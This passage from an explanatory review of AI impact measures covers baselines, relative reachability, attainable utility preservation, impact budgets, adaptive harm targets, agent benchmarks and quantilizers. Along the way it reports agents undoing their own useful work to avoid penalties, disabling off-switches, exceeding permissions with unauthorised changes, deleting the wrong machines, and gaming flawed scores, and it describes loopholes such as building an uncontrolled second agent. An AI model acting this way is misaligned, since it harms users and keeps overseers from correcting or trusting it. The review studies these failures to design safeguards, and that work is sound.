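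Comparing an agent's effects with what would have happened without it fails when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent is penalised at every step after collecting its points. It can minimise the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. With several of the measures the agent did so and scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Researchers call this behaviour offsetting. A medical system with the same baseline could have a reason to cure a patient and then make sure the patient still died when the illness would have killed them.

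Offsetting can also be useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so it should undo its own action by closing the door. An agent needs some way to distinguish effects that are only a means to the task, like the open door, from effects that are the purpose of the task, like the intact vase on the belt.

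One proposal is to let the agent undo anything, but to keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no finished state. A reward large enough to protect the result might also lead the agent to cause other damage, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. The researchers suggest using a causal diagram to identify the effects of achieving the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo them. This method only works for tasks with a definite goal.

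Offsetting also becomes more dangerous the longer a change has been in place. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in their review *Low-impact agency* that people make decisions based on what an agent has changed. Putting a chair back after a minute is harmless, but removing a bridge ten years after building it would cut off everyone who had moved to the other side.

### Doing nothing from now on

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) moved the comparison to the present with the stepwise inaction baseline. Before each step, the agent compares what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it does nothing, taking everything it has already done as given. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so putting it back on the belt would add another penalty.

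A comparison made right after each action can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The agent therefore has to simulate several steps ahead, once for taking the action and once for doing nothing, assuming in each case that it does nothing more.

Simulating the future as if the agent does nothing after its current action causes problems. Suppose an agent opens the front door, and wind will break a vase if the door stays open. The simulated future includes the broken vase, so the method penalizes the agent when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent couldn't sensibly plan a jump either, because in the simulation it takes off and then makes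 no attempt to land.

Doing nothing is also a bad baseline for driving. It is unsafe, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that when the baseline outcome is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone would have to work out an equivalent for every other kind of task.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe course of action. A later paper from Krakovna's group, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), treats it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for harm it didn't cause. The paper leaves open how to choose that default. An ethics board uses participants' usual care to work out what risk a study adds, and ordinary risk to judge how much is acceptable. The default course of events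 is likewise the right reference for working out what an agent caused, but not for judging how much of that is acceptable.

### Effects lost in the noise

All these baselines have trouble with chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. Compared with the world where the AI was off, the country has a different leader, so making breakfast looks like an enormous intervention.

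Small actions can also change the weather, so even moving across a room can look like a large act. A designer could set a high λ, the weight on impact, but the agent would then never move. With a low λ, the agent can act, but the penalty may no longer distinguish harmless changes in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they can trace more of these effects.

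Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Before breakfast, nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push the vote, so Alice's chance of winning was about 50 percent with or without the AI. If the AI had rigged the count, her chance would have risen to nearly 100 percent, so only the rigging would qualify as a large impact.

To apply this to the whole world, they describe it by millions or even billions of coarse features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be one combination of values for all the features, X the case where the AI is switched on, and ¬X the case where it isn't. One version of their measure is:

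impact = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the features, because the AI only estimates the probabilities. There are many features because an AI that seized control of the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. The features also have to be coarse enough to hide the AI's normal operation. For example, the electricity use of the whole county might be coarse enough, but the AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal that it was running.

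Taking the largest difference can miss large changes, because with billions of features, every exact combination is very unlikely. Suppose the world would otherwise end up in one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, and the AI moves it into one of 1,000 others, also equally likely. The future is now completely different, but no single probability has changed by more than 0.001. Adding up the differences would detect this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

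They also describe low impact as undetectable. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, their impact is "lost in the noise of the world". Of the ways to measure impact, this comes closest to using background risk, because the world's ordinary variation limits what counts as low impact.

But harm can fall within ordinary variation and still be unacceptable. Suppose the number of fatal accidents in a city typically rises or falls by 20 from year to year. An AI that caused three more would hardly change the probability of any particular total, even though three people would die. An AI could also cause more harm unnoticed where life is less stable, such as a few extra power cuts in a city that has them every week. Kopelman made much the same objection to the relative standard.

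Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had turned the comparison of probabilities into a working method.

### Counting the options that remain

Other researchers measure an action by the possibilities it removes. Moving a vase counts for less than breaking it, since someone can move it back. An early version penalised an agent for making the baseline state unreachable. But once the agent breaks one vase, the baseline is unreachable and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking another 99 adds no further penalty.

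Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which looks at how many states the agent can no longer reach:

impact = the average, over all states x, of max(R(baseline; x) − R(actual; x), 0)

Here R(actual; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from the actual state to x, and R(baseline; x) is the same for the baseline. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are 10 possible states, and the agent could still reach all of them if it did nothing. If it instead pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out, it can reach only 4, so the penalty is 6/10. If it pushes the box sideways and can still reach 9, the penalty is 1/10.

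In a gridworld with such a box, agents with no penalty and agents with the all-or-nothing penalty both took the short route and trapped the box in the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer, safer route. But calculating relative reachability involves every pair of states, which is feasible for a few dozen squares but not for an office.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces the states with a set of side goals. The agent pays for changing how well it could achieve them, whether or not it ever tries to:

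penalty for action a = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is the best score the agent could expect on side goal i after taking action a, and Σ sums over all the side goals. Suppose there are two side goals, with scores of 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing. Action A lowers only the first score, to 7, so its penalty is 3/18 (about 0.17). Action B lowers only the first score, to 9.5, so its penalty is 0.5/18 (about 0.03). If A scores 0.1 more than B on the task itself, the agent will prefer B once λ is above 0.72.

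The side goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that using random goals still protects things people care about, because very different goals depend on the same conditions. Going hiking, for example, makes it harder to reach the airport quickly, which is an unrelated goal. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down.

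AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve side goals, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent can't achieve anything after someone switches it off, so disabling the switch improves its prospects on almost every side goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every change can also make it harder for the agent to improve things.

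### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to complete a task without trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet from reaching someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
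| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with doing nothing from now on | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failures on the vase and the pallet are what we would expect from the baselines. Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the experiment is better evidence about those two choices than about side goals. They got good results with only five random side goals.

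These worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test, a large grid where patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. An agent can disturb a pattern just by coming near it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

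Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the SafeLife grid world. They rewarded the agent for creating or removing cells of certain colours and gave it no reward for leaving the green ones alone. They measured side effects by comparing the final green patterns with those that would have developed without the agent. The AUP agent had one side goal, produced by a small neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number.

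| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of an unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduced side effects in every task and clearly lowered the agent's reward in only one. A cruder penalty on any departure from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little else was changing. In the fourth, where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered and usually got no reward.

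The size of the improvement is less certain. When the researchers reran the easy task to test different settings, AUP's default settings kept 98 percent of the reward but left just over half of the side effects, compared with 27.8 percent in the earlier run. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact but says that it doesn't reliably prevent AI systems from seeking power. Naiff and Goel describe one loophole. AUP limits changes in what the agent itself can do, so the agent might build a second agent, outside its control, whose growing abilities don't add to the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the AUP penalty to language-model agents. To hold harm to a target rate, they adjusted λ while the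 agent was working.

### Large changes and harmful ones

A good baseline and a workable formula don't solve the problem that a large change may be harmless and a small one deadly. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant. The designer rewards it for production and penalises it for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Depending on the reaction the AI uses, the waste may be harmless, such as oxygen, or poisonous.

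Suppose one reaction makes 100 kilograms of product and 10 of toxic waste, while another makes 100 kilograms of product and 50 of oxygen. If the AI gets one point per kilogram of product and loses λ points per kilogram of by-product, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the harmless one 100 − 50λ. The AI chooses the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 10, and shuts the plant when λ is above 10. The two reactions tie when λ is zero, so no penalty weight makes the AI prefer the harmless one.

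Weighing change by mass gives even stranger results on a larger scale. Naiff and Goel describe an AI which realises that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. By that measure, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. A penalty on change can also discourage good side effects. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would give the AI a reason not to use it.

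One argument for measuring size anyway is that people disagree less about which changes are big than about which are good. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact. A cautious designer could count an act as large if anyone considers it large. This might help detect drastic acts, but it wouldn't help to choose between two chemical reactions.

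AUP would also let the designer choose side goals that reflect what people value, such as keeping the workers healthy and the river clean. But somebody would then have to list everything that matters, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. An ethics board accepts that job, and its members would consider what the waste contains as well as how much of it there is.

A measure that the agent calculates for itself also misses mistakes such as the deleted home directory, because the agent doesn't foresee the damage. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could gain by adopting a false picture of the world in which its actions look harmless.

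### Permission as a baseline

Some recent tests of language-model agents avoid these predictions by comparing what an agent did with what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one such test, published in October, with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised. A program then checked the record of the agent's actions and counted any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

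The researchers ran 11 models on every task, 2,211 runs in all. The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent, ranging from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are somewhat dated. The agents did worst on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fitted the description. In 38.8 percent of these runs, they went ahead without asking, despite instructions to ask.

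*VeriHarm-Bench* (November 2026) tests coding agents for the same combination of success and damage. An agent may finish a harmless task but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls, and a user who sees that the task is done may never look for the damage.

Using permission as the baseline solves several of the earlier problems. The intended work isn't penalised because the user authorised it, so the agent has no reason to undo it. Nobody has to simulate a world without the AI. The check also works when an agent is mistaken about what it is doing. For example, the OpenAI agent that deleted the wrong three virtual machines would have committed three violations.

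But counting breaches of permission doesn't measure harm either. The office test records whether an unauthorised change reached anyone outside the organisation, but not how much damage it did, so a stray comment on a ticket and a cancelled series of meetings each count as a violation. A user can also authorise something that harms a colleague. The 15.2 percent figure compares the agents with perfect obedience, which no human assistant achieves. To compare it with background risk, we would need to know how often office workers overstep their instructions in the same situations.

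## Setting the amount of side effect allowed

A designer with a baseline and a measure can score the side effects of each action, but still has to decide how high a score to allow. The designer can lower the penalty weight λ until the agent starts working, give the agent a fixed budget of impact, or set a target for how often the agent may cause harm. The target is the easiest of these limits to base on background risk, but it works badly for rare disasters and for harms that nobody notices.

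### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

The designer can start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it step by step and stop at the first setting where the agent does useful work. Turner and colleagues suggest this for AUP because the settings tried before the right one err on the side of caution.

Take the two actions from the AUP example, and suppose that A earns 1.0 on the task and B earns 0.9, while doing nothing scores 0. The designer would like the agent to choose B, which gives up a tenth of the reward to avoid five-sixths of the impact. The scores are:

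A: 1.0 − λ × 3/18

B: 0.9 − λ × 0.5/18

When λ is above 32.4, the agent does nothing. Between 0.72 and 32.4 it chooses B, and below 0.72 it chooses A. A designer can easily find the middle range by starting λ at 100 and lowering it by 10 each time, since the agent switches to B at 30.

The range shrinks quickly if B has more impact:

| B's penalty | Values of λ at which the agent chooses B |
|---|---|
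| 0.5/18 | 0.72 to 32.4 |
| 2.6/18 | 4.5 to 6.2 |
| 2.8/18 | None |
| 4/18 | None |

With a penalty of 2.6/18, a designer who tries 10, 7 and 4 will see the agent do nothing twice and then choose A. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might similarly take a million steps through settings where the AI does nothing, then skip the safe settings and land on a dangerous one with the next step. Smaller steps would help, but the designer doesn't know in advance how small they need to be.

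The last two rows have no safe setting, because the agent switches straight from doing nothing to A when λ falls below 6. This is unsurprising when B's penalty is 4/18, since B earns less than A and has more impact. But at 2.8/18, B has less impact than A and the agent still never chooses it, because B scores higher than A only when λ is above 9, where doing nothing beats both.

A hard cap on impact would solve this problem. If the designer prohibited any action with a penalty above 2.8/18, the agent would choose B. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can replace such a cap. But when an agent chooses among a few separate actions, some caps have no matching value of λ.

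An overshoot matters more when the designer tunes λ on a real system than in a simulation. In a simulation, a designer who sees the agent choose A can go back and try λ = 5. On a real server, the agent may already have deleted the files. Armstrong and Levinstein were thinking of very powerful systems, where there might be no second attempt.

They also doubt that a safe range always exists. People may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI acted, and this could affect economic policy or later AI development. If the measure counts all those consequences, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. This objection is weaker against AUP, which counts only changes in what the agent itself can do.

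In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the upper limit on the penalty weight λ was predictable. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its side goals. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal was therefore λ × 1, and no agent with λ above 1 reached it. In the crate world, lowering λ too far brought the side effects back.

A value of λ means little outside the system it was tuned for. If a designer multiplies all task rewards by 10, λ must also rise tenfold to produce the same behaviour. A regulator therefore couldn't sensibly require every AI system to use a λ of at least 0.67, the way it can limit a child's blood draw to 50 millilitres.

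Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. This supports starting with a high λ when the reward is untested and lowering it as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't settle where to stop. A designer who stops as soon as the agent is useful allows as much impact as the task requires, whether or not the task is worth it, like an ethics board that approves whatever risk a study needs.

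### A budget measured in paperclips

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), an earlier proposal for AUP, expresses the limit as a multiple of one small act. The designer builds a device that makes a single paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The agent estimates how much using the device would change its ability to achieve its side goals, and this amount becomes the impact unit. The designer then allows a budget of N units:

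total score = task score − total impact / (N × impact unit)

The task score lies between 0 and 1, so any plan that uses more than N units scores below zero, and the agent does better by doing nothing.

Suppose making a paperclip has an impact of 0.002, on the same scale that gives A an impact of 3/18 and B 0.5/18. A then has as much impact as making about 83 paperclips, and B as much as making about 14. A budget of 50 paperclips rules out A and gives B a score of about 0.62. Dividing impact by 50 × 0.002 is the same as setting λ to 10, so the budget is a penalty weight in a unit that is easier to understand.

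If using the device had an unexpectedly large impact, the unit would be too large and the agent could do more damage within its budget. An agent might also gain by making the device more disruptive. Turner therefore suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar acts, keeping the lowest value ever calculated, and penalising any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. These rules address the problem that Facebook's experiment raised, that a company can loosen its own limit if it controls what counts as ordinary.

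The later version of AUP usually divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve its side goals. An agent with ten times the ability can therefore cause ten times as much change for the same penalty, so the most powerful systems get the loosest limits. Using a divisor that can only decrease avoids this problem.

A budget in paperclips resembles the daily-life standard in comparing an unfamiliar action with a familiar one, but it differs in two ways. Turner chose the paperclip because making one changes very little, whereas the daily-life standard uses risks that people supposedly accept. Ordinary risk also sets the limit for a minimal-risk study, while the paperclip is only the unit. The number of paperclips, N, sets the limit, so a budget of 50 paperclips is no easier to justify than a λ of 10.

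A designer could bring the two closer by choosing a reference act whose side effects people already tolerate, such as a colleague tidying a shared folder, and setting N to 1. Someone would then have to decide which colleague and which folder, much as boards have to decide whose daily life to use. The budget would still measure the size of a change, not its harm. Sending a customer's medical records to a stranger might hardly alter what the agent can do, and so use less of the budget than tidying the folder.

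In Turner's proposal, the designer chooses both the act and the budget, starting with a small N, raising it slowly and stopping as soon as the system is useful. Turner concedes that this invites abuse by greedy people, and sees no way to find the lowest workable and safe level automatically without a judgement about values. A company that earns money at N = 50 will be tempted to try 60. Researchers don't approve their own studies, partly because they are keen for them to go ahead. Similarly, someone who doesn't profit from the agent should probably set N.

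### Adjusting λ to a target rate

The designer can instead choose how often harm may happen and let experience determine λ. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, provide a rule for this. The designer picks a target rate α and updates λ after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − α)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the step caused harm and 0 if it didn't. The number η sets how strongly λ reacts. (In the original rule the signs are reversed, because a higher λ there makes the agent bolder.)

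With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one harm raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps cancel one harm, so λ stays level over time only if harm occurs in 1 step out of 20, the 5 percent target.

Adding up all the updates shows why the rule works:

harm rate after t steps = α + (current λ − starting λ) / (η × t)

λ can't rise forever. At some level the agent is so cautious that it causes little or no harm, and λ stops rising. The top of the fraction therefore has a maximum, while the bottom keeps growing, so the harm rate can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks towards zero.

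This can take many steps. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the agent is safe only when λ is above 32.4, at which point it does nothing. The guarantee then allows a harm rate of up to 37.5 percent after 1,000 steps, 8.3 percent after 10,000 and 5.3 percent after 100,000.

The guarantee doesn't require the future to resemble the past, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But it requires some setting of λ that makes the agent safe enough, either at once or within a fixed number of steps. For example, a robot may need a few steps to get out of someone's way. If the most cautious setting makes a car stop steering on a motorway, the rule can't help.

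The rule can also turn a limit into a quota. Suppose A always causes harm and B never does. Starting from λ = 0, the agent chooses A eight times, which brings λ to 0.76, and then switches to B. Each step with B lowers λ slightly, and when λ drops below 0.72, the agent chooses A again. From then on it causes harm once every 20 steps, even though B earns 90 percent as much as A.

An ethics board wouldn't accept this, because researchers have to minimise risk as well as stay within a limit. The designer can prevent it by never letting λ fall below a floor. With a floor of 1, the agent in this example would settle on B and do no further harm. The guarantee would still hold, since a floor only makes the agent more cautious. But the designer would need to know roughly how high to set the floor, which brings back the problem of tuning.

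### Tests of the adjustment rule

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in simulations. In one, a robot grabbed items from a conveyor belt, and a faster belt brought more items but caused more failed grasps. The rule adjusted the speed directly, with a target of 5 percent failures. Over 1,000 runs, the average failure rate stayed within the target, and the rule did as well as a controller given the right speed in advance. An algorithm designed only to maximise successful grasps picked up more items but exceeded the failure target.

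In another test, a simulated robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real video. The rule adjusted the weight the robot's planner gave to distance from people, with a target of two metres.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 seconds | Yes |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | No |
| Adjustment rule, η = 50 | 20.0 seconds | Yes |
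| Adjustment rule, η = 100 | 17.4 seconds | No |
| Adjustment rule, η = 1,000 | 16.2 seconds | No |

The rule gave a much better balance than either fixed planner, but only when λ reacted quickly enough. At η = 50, the robot hit someone even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, comfortably more than the target, so meeting a target on average doesn't prevent a serious accident.

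A developer with enough labelled examples can also set the limit before the agent starts work. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for agents that operate a phone. A second model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and the agent proceeds only if the score is below a threshold. Given n examples, they choose the highest threshold for which:

(harmful examples below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

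With 999 examples and a target of 1 percent, the threshold can let through at most 9 harmful ones. Unlike the adjustment rule, this method assumes that future actions will resemble the examples.

Feng and colleagues say that a user who sets α to 0.01 can expect no more than 1 percent of the agent's autonomous actions to be harmful. But their formula measures harm as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the check blocks. If the check blocks half of the proposals, up to 2 percent of the actions that go ahead could be harmful. A developer who promises a harm rate should specify whether it is a share of the actions proposed or of the actions carried out.

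Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can also achieve a low harm rate by hardly acting, so they measured success on 20 ordinary phone tasks too. The agent completed 8 with their system and 6 without it. The check didn't obviously make it less useful, though 20 tasks is a very small sample.

### Taking the target from a background rate

Because α is a rate of harm, a designer can compare it directly with background risk. In the invented company records used earlier, engineers permanently lost a day's work in 5 out of 10,000 tasks. If each task counts as one step, the designer could set α for that harm at 0.0005. It would then take 1,999 harmless tasks to offset one lost day.

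The designer could also aim for a fraction of the background rate. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft teaching text, considers a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. Traffic kills about 4 in 100,000 people a year, and the text suggests that an individual may well accept an added risk in the same range. By the same reasoning, a designer might let an agent lose work a quarter as often as engineers do.

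A background rate can be too lenient if people expect better from a mature product. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a vehicle safety conference, describes a talk about established criteria that use a reference rate of critical events, such as one death per billion hours. According to the preview, these criteria are inconsistent with the record of mature safety-critical systems in cars, and the speaker proposes aiming for effectively no incidents across the whole fleet. Similarly, a company whose backup software has never lost a file shouldn't let a new agent lose files as often as a tired engineer does.

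Each kind of harm needs its own target, because an overall average can hide failures in a small but dangerous part of an agent's work. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the separate fields that an agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Fields that determine where something goes made up about 12 percent of the total. If every failure fell on those fields, an overall limit of 1 percent would allow them to fail about 8 percent of the time (1% / 0.12).

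### Rare harms and unseen ones

A developer who sets a separate target for each kind of action needs separate data for each. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the lowest rate the developer can certify is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples of that kind of action. A target of 1 percent therefore needs at least 99 examples, and a target of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999. The guarantee holds only on average, so it is weaker than the evidence from 300,000 clean tasks discussed earlier. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords or other credentials. For the model with the most favourable data, the lowest rate they could certify for those fields averaged 6.7 percent.

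The adjustment rule needs no examples in advance, but λ rises only after harm has happened. Suppose α is 1 in 100,000, the rate at which the engineers in the invented records lost customer data, and η is still 0.1. If λ starts at 0 and action A destroys customer data every time, the agent will destroy it eight times before switching to B. If λ starts at a cautious 40, each harmless step lowers it by only 0.000001, and the agent will do nothing for 7.6 million steps before it first chooses B. A larger η would shorten both delays, but if λ started too low, at least one disaster would still have to happen before it rose.

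Averaging makes little sense for such harms anyway. A person who loses a day's work may gain more than that from the agent over a year, but no number of harmless steps makes up for a death. Overman and Bayati, who applied this rule to AUP's penalty weight, say the rule doesn't handle extremely rare catastrophes well. A designer is better off preventing these with backups or by denying the agent access to systems where it could cause them.

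The rule also depends on people noticing harm. If an agent deletes a file and nobody finds out, the step counts as harmless and λ falls. If people notice only one harm in five, the rule will hold the observed rate at 5 percent while the true rate is 25 percent. A developer whose customers seldom check the agent's work would therefore get a less cautious agent than a developer whose customers check carefully.

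Late discovery causes a milder version of the same problem. If a user finds the missing file a month later, the developer can raise λ then, but the agent will have worked under a looser limit for that month. A company can estimate how much harm it misses by thoroughly checking a random sample of tasks. If the sample shows that people notice one harm in five, the company has to set α at 1 percent to keep the true rate at 5 percent.

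## Limiting harm to a multiple of what people already cause

An ethics board compares a study's risks with the danger people face in daily life. A target rate taken from engineers' records is instead based on the harm people cause while working. Choosing one reference over the other can change a limit a hundredfold.

### Danger faced and harm caused

Suppose 100 colleagues share a server, and each accidentally destroys one file a year that belongs to another colleague. Together they lose 100 files a year, or one each on average. The company then adds an AI agent. If the agent is allowed to cause as much harm as an ordinary colleague causes, it can destroy one file a year. If it is allowed to add as much danger as each colleague already faces, it can destroy 100 files a year, which would double everyone's losses.

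A limit based on the harm people already cause can also be looser than one based on minimal risk. Surgeons injure patients far more often than healthy people get injured on an ordinary day, so a surgical robot that matched surgeons' record would still exceed minimal risk.

Some danger exists even when nobody acts. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases adapted from primary-care doctors' real requests for a specialist's advice. Following a system's advice could lead to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. Every system therefore did better than doing nothing, but for a patient who would otherwise see a doctor, the relevant comparison is with doctors. Many of the systems also scored above the generalist doctors in the same study.

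More than 80 percent of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. An omission leaves the patient in danger from the illness. If a regulator counted only the harm that advice causes, doing nothing would look perfectly safe, so whoever sets such a limit has to decide whether failing to help counts toward it.

### How a quantilizer works

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that ties an AI system's harm to the harm people cause. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the most useful things that people might do anyway. It has four steps:

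1. Take a reference policy, a trusted way of acting such as ordinary human conduct, and estimate how often it leads to each action.
2. Rank the actions by how well they score on the task.
3. Keep the top fraction q, measured by how often people take the actions.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to how often people take it.

Suppose that in 50 percent of cases, engineers who need disk space ask colleagues to tidy up, which frees 2 gigabytes. In 40 percent they delete temporary files (5 gigabytes), in 9 percent they compress old logs (8 gigabytes), and in 1 percent they delete the backups (10 gigabytes). The score counts only the space freed.

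| q | Chance of deleting the backups | Average space freed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the engineers) | 1% | 3.8 GB |
| 0.5 | 2% | 5.6 GB |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.2 GB |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 GB |

At q = 0.1, the system chooses only between deleting the backups and deleting the logs, which together make up 10 percent of engineers' deletions. It frees more than twice as much space as the engineers do, but deletes the backups ten times as often.

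The limit on harm follows from the third and fourth steps. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one by q to make them add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a) / q for the actions it keeps, and 0 for the rest

No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that this also holds for an action on the borderline, which the quantilizer keeps only in part. An event such as a data loss may follow from many actions, each with its own chance of causing it. Multiplying Q(a) and D(a)/q by that chance, and adding up over all the actions, gives:

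P(event under the quantilizer) ≤ P(event under the reference policy) / q

With q = 0.01, a harm that people cause once in a million tries happens at most once in 10,000. The designer doesn't need a list of harms, because the bound covers every event, including those nobody thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

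### The same limit on success

The bound limits successes by the same multiple as harms because it does not distinguish between them. With q = 0.01, a success that people reach once in a million tries can happen at most once in 10,000. To raise that limit to once in 100, the designer would have to set q to 0.0001, and a one-in-a-million harm could then also happen as often as once in 100 tries.

Harm reaches its ceiling only if the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones, as deleting the backups was. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer causes no more harm than people do, while the best successes still become 100 times as common. But a designer who knew that harm was unrelated to the score would have little need for the bound.

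A natural way to choose q is to divide the background risk, which is the reference policy's harm rate, by the highest harm rate anyone would accept. If engineers destroy customer records in 1 task out of 100,000, and the company would accept 1 in 20,000, q is 0.2. If the company accepts only the engineers' own rate, q is 1, and the agent can only copy the engineers. A quantilizer therefore can't guarantee that it will do better work than people while causing no more harm than they do.

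According to MIRI, Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better. This makes sense because, if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best strategy is to raise the likelihood of the highest-scoring actions to that limit. So a cleverer design can't avoid the trade-off without using more information about which actions are harmful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind doesn't expect uniformly weaker optimisation to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it would reduce performance too much.

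Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to travel. A system that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

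### Imitators that ask for help

Plain imitation is the case where q = 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. It could still save them a lot of work. But while a system is learning to imitate from examples, it may do things those people never would.

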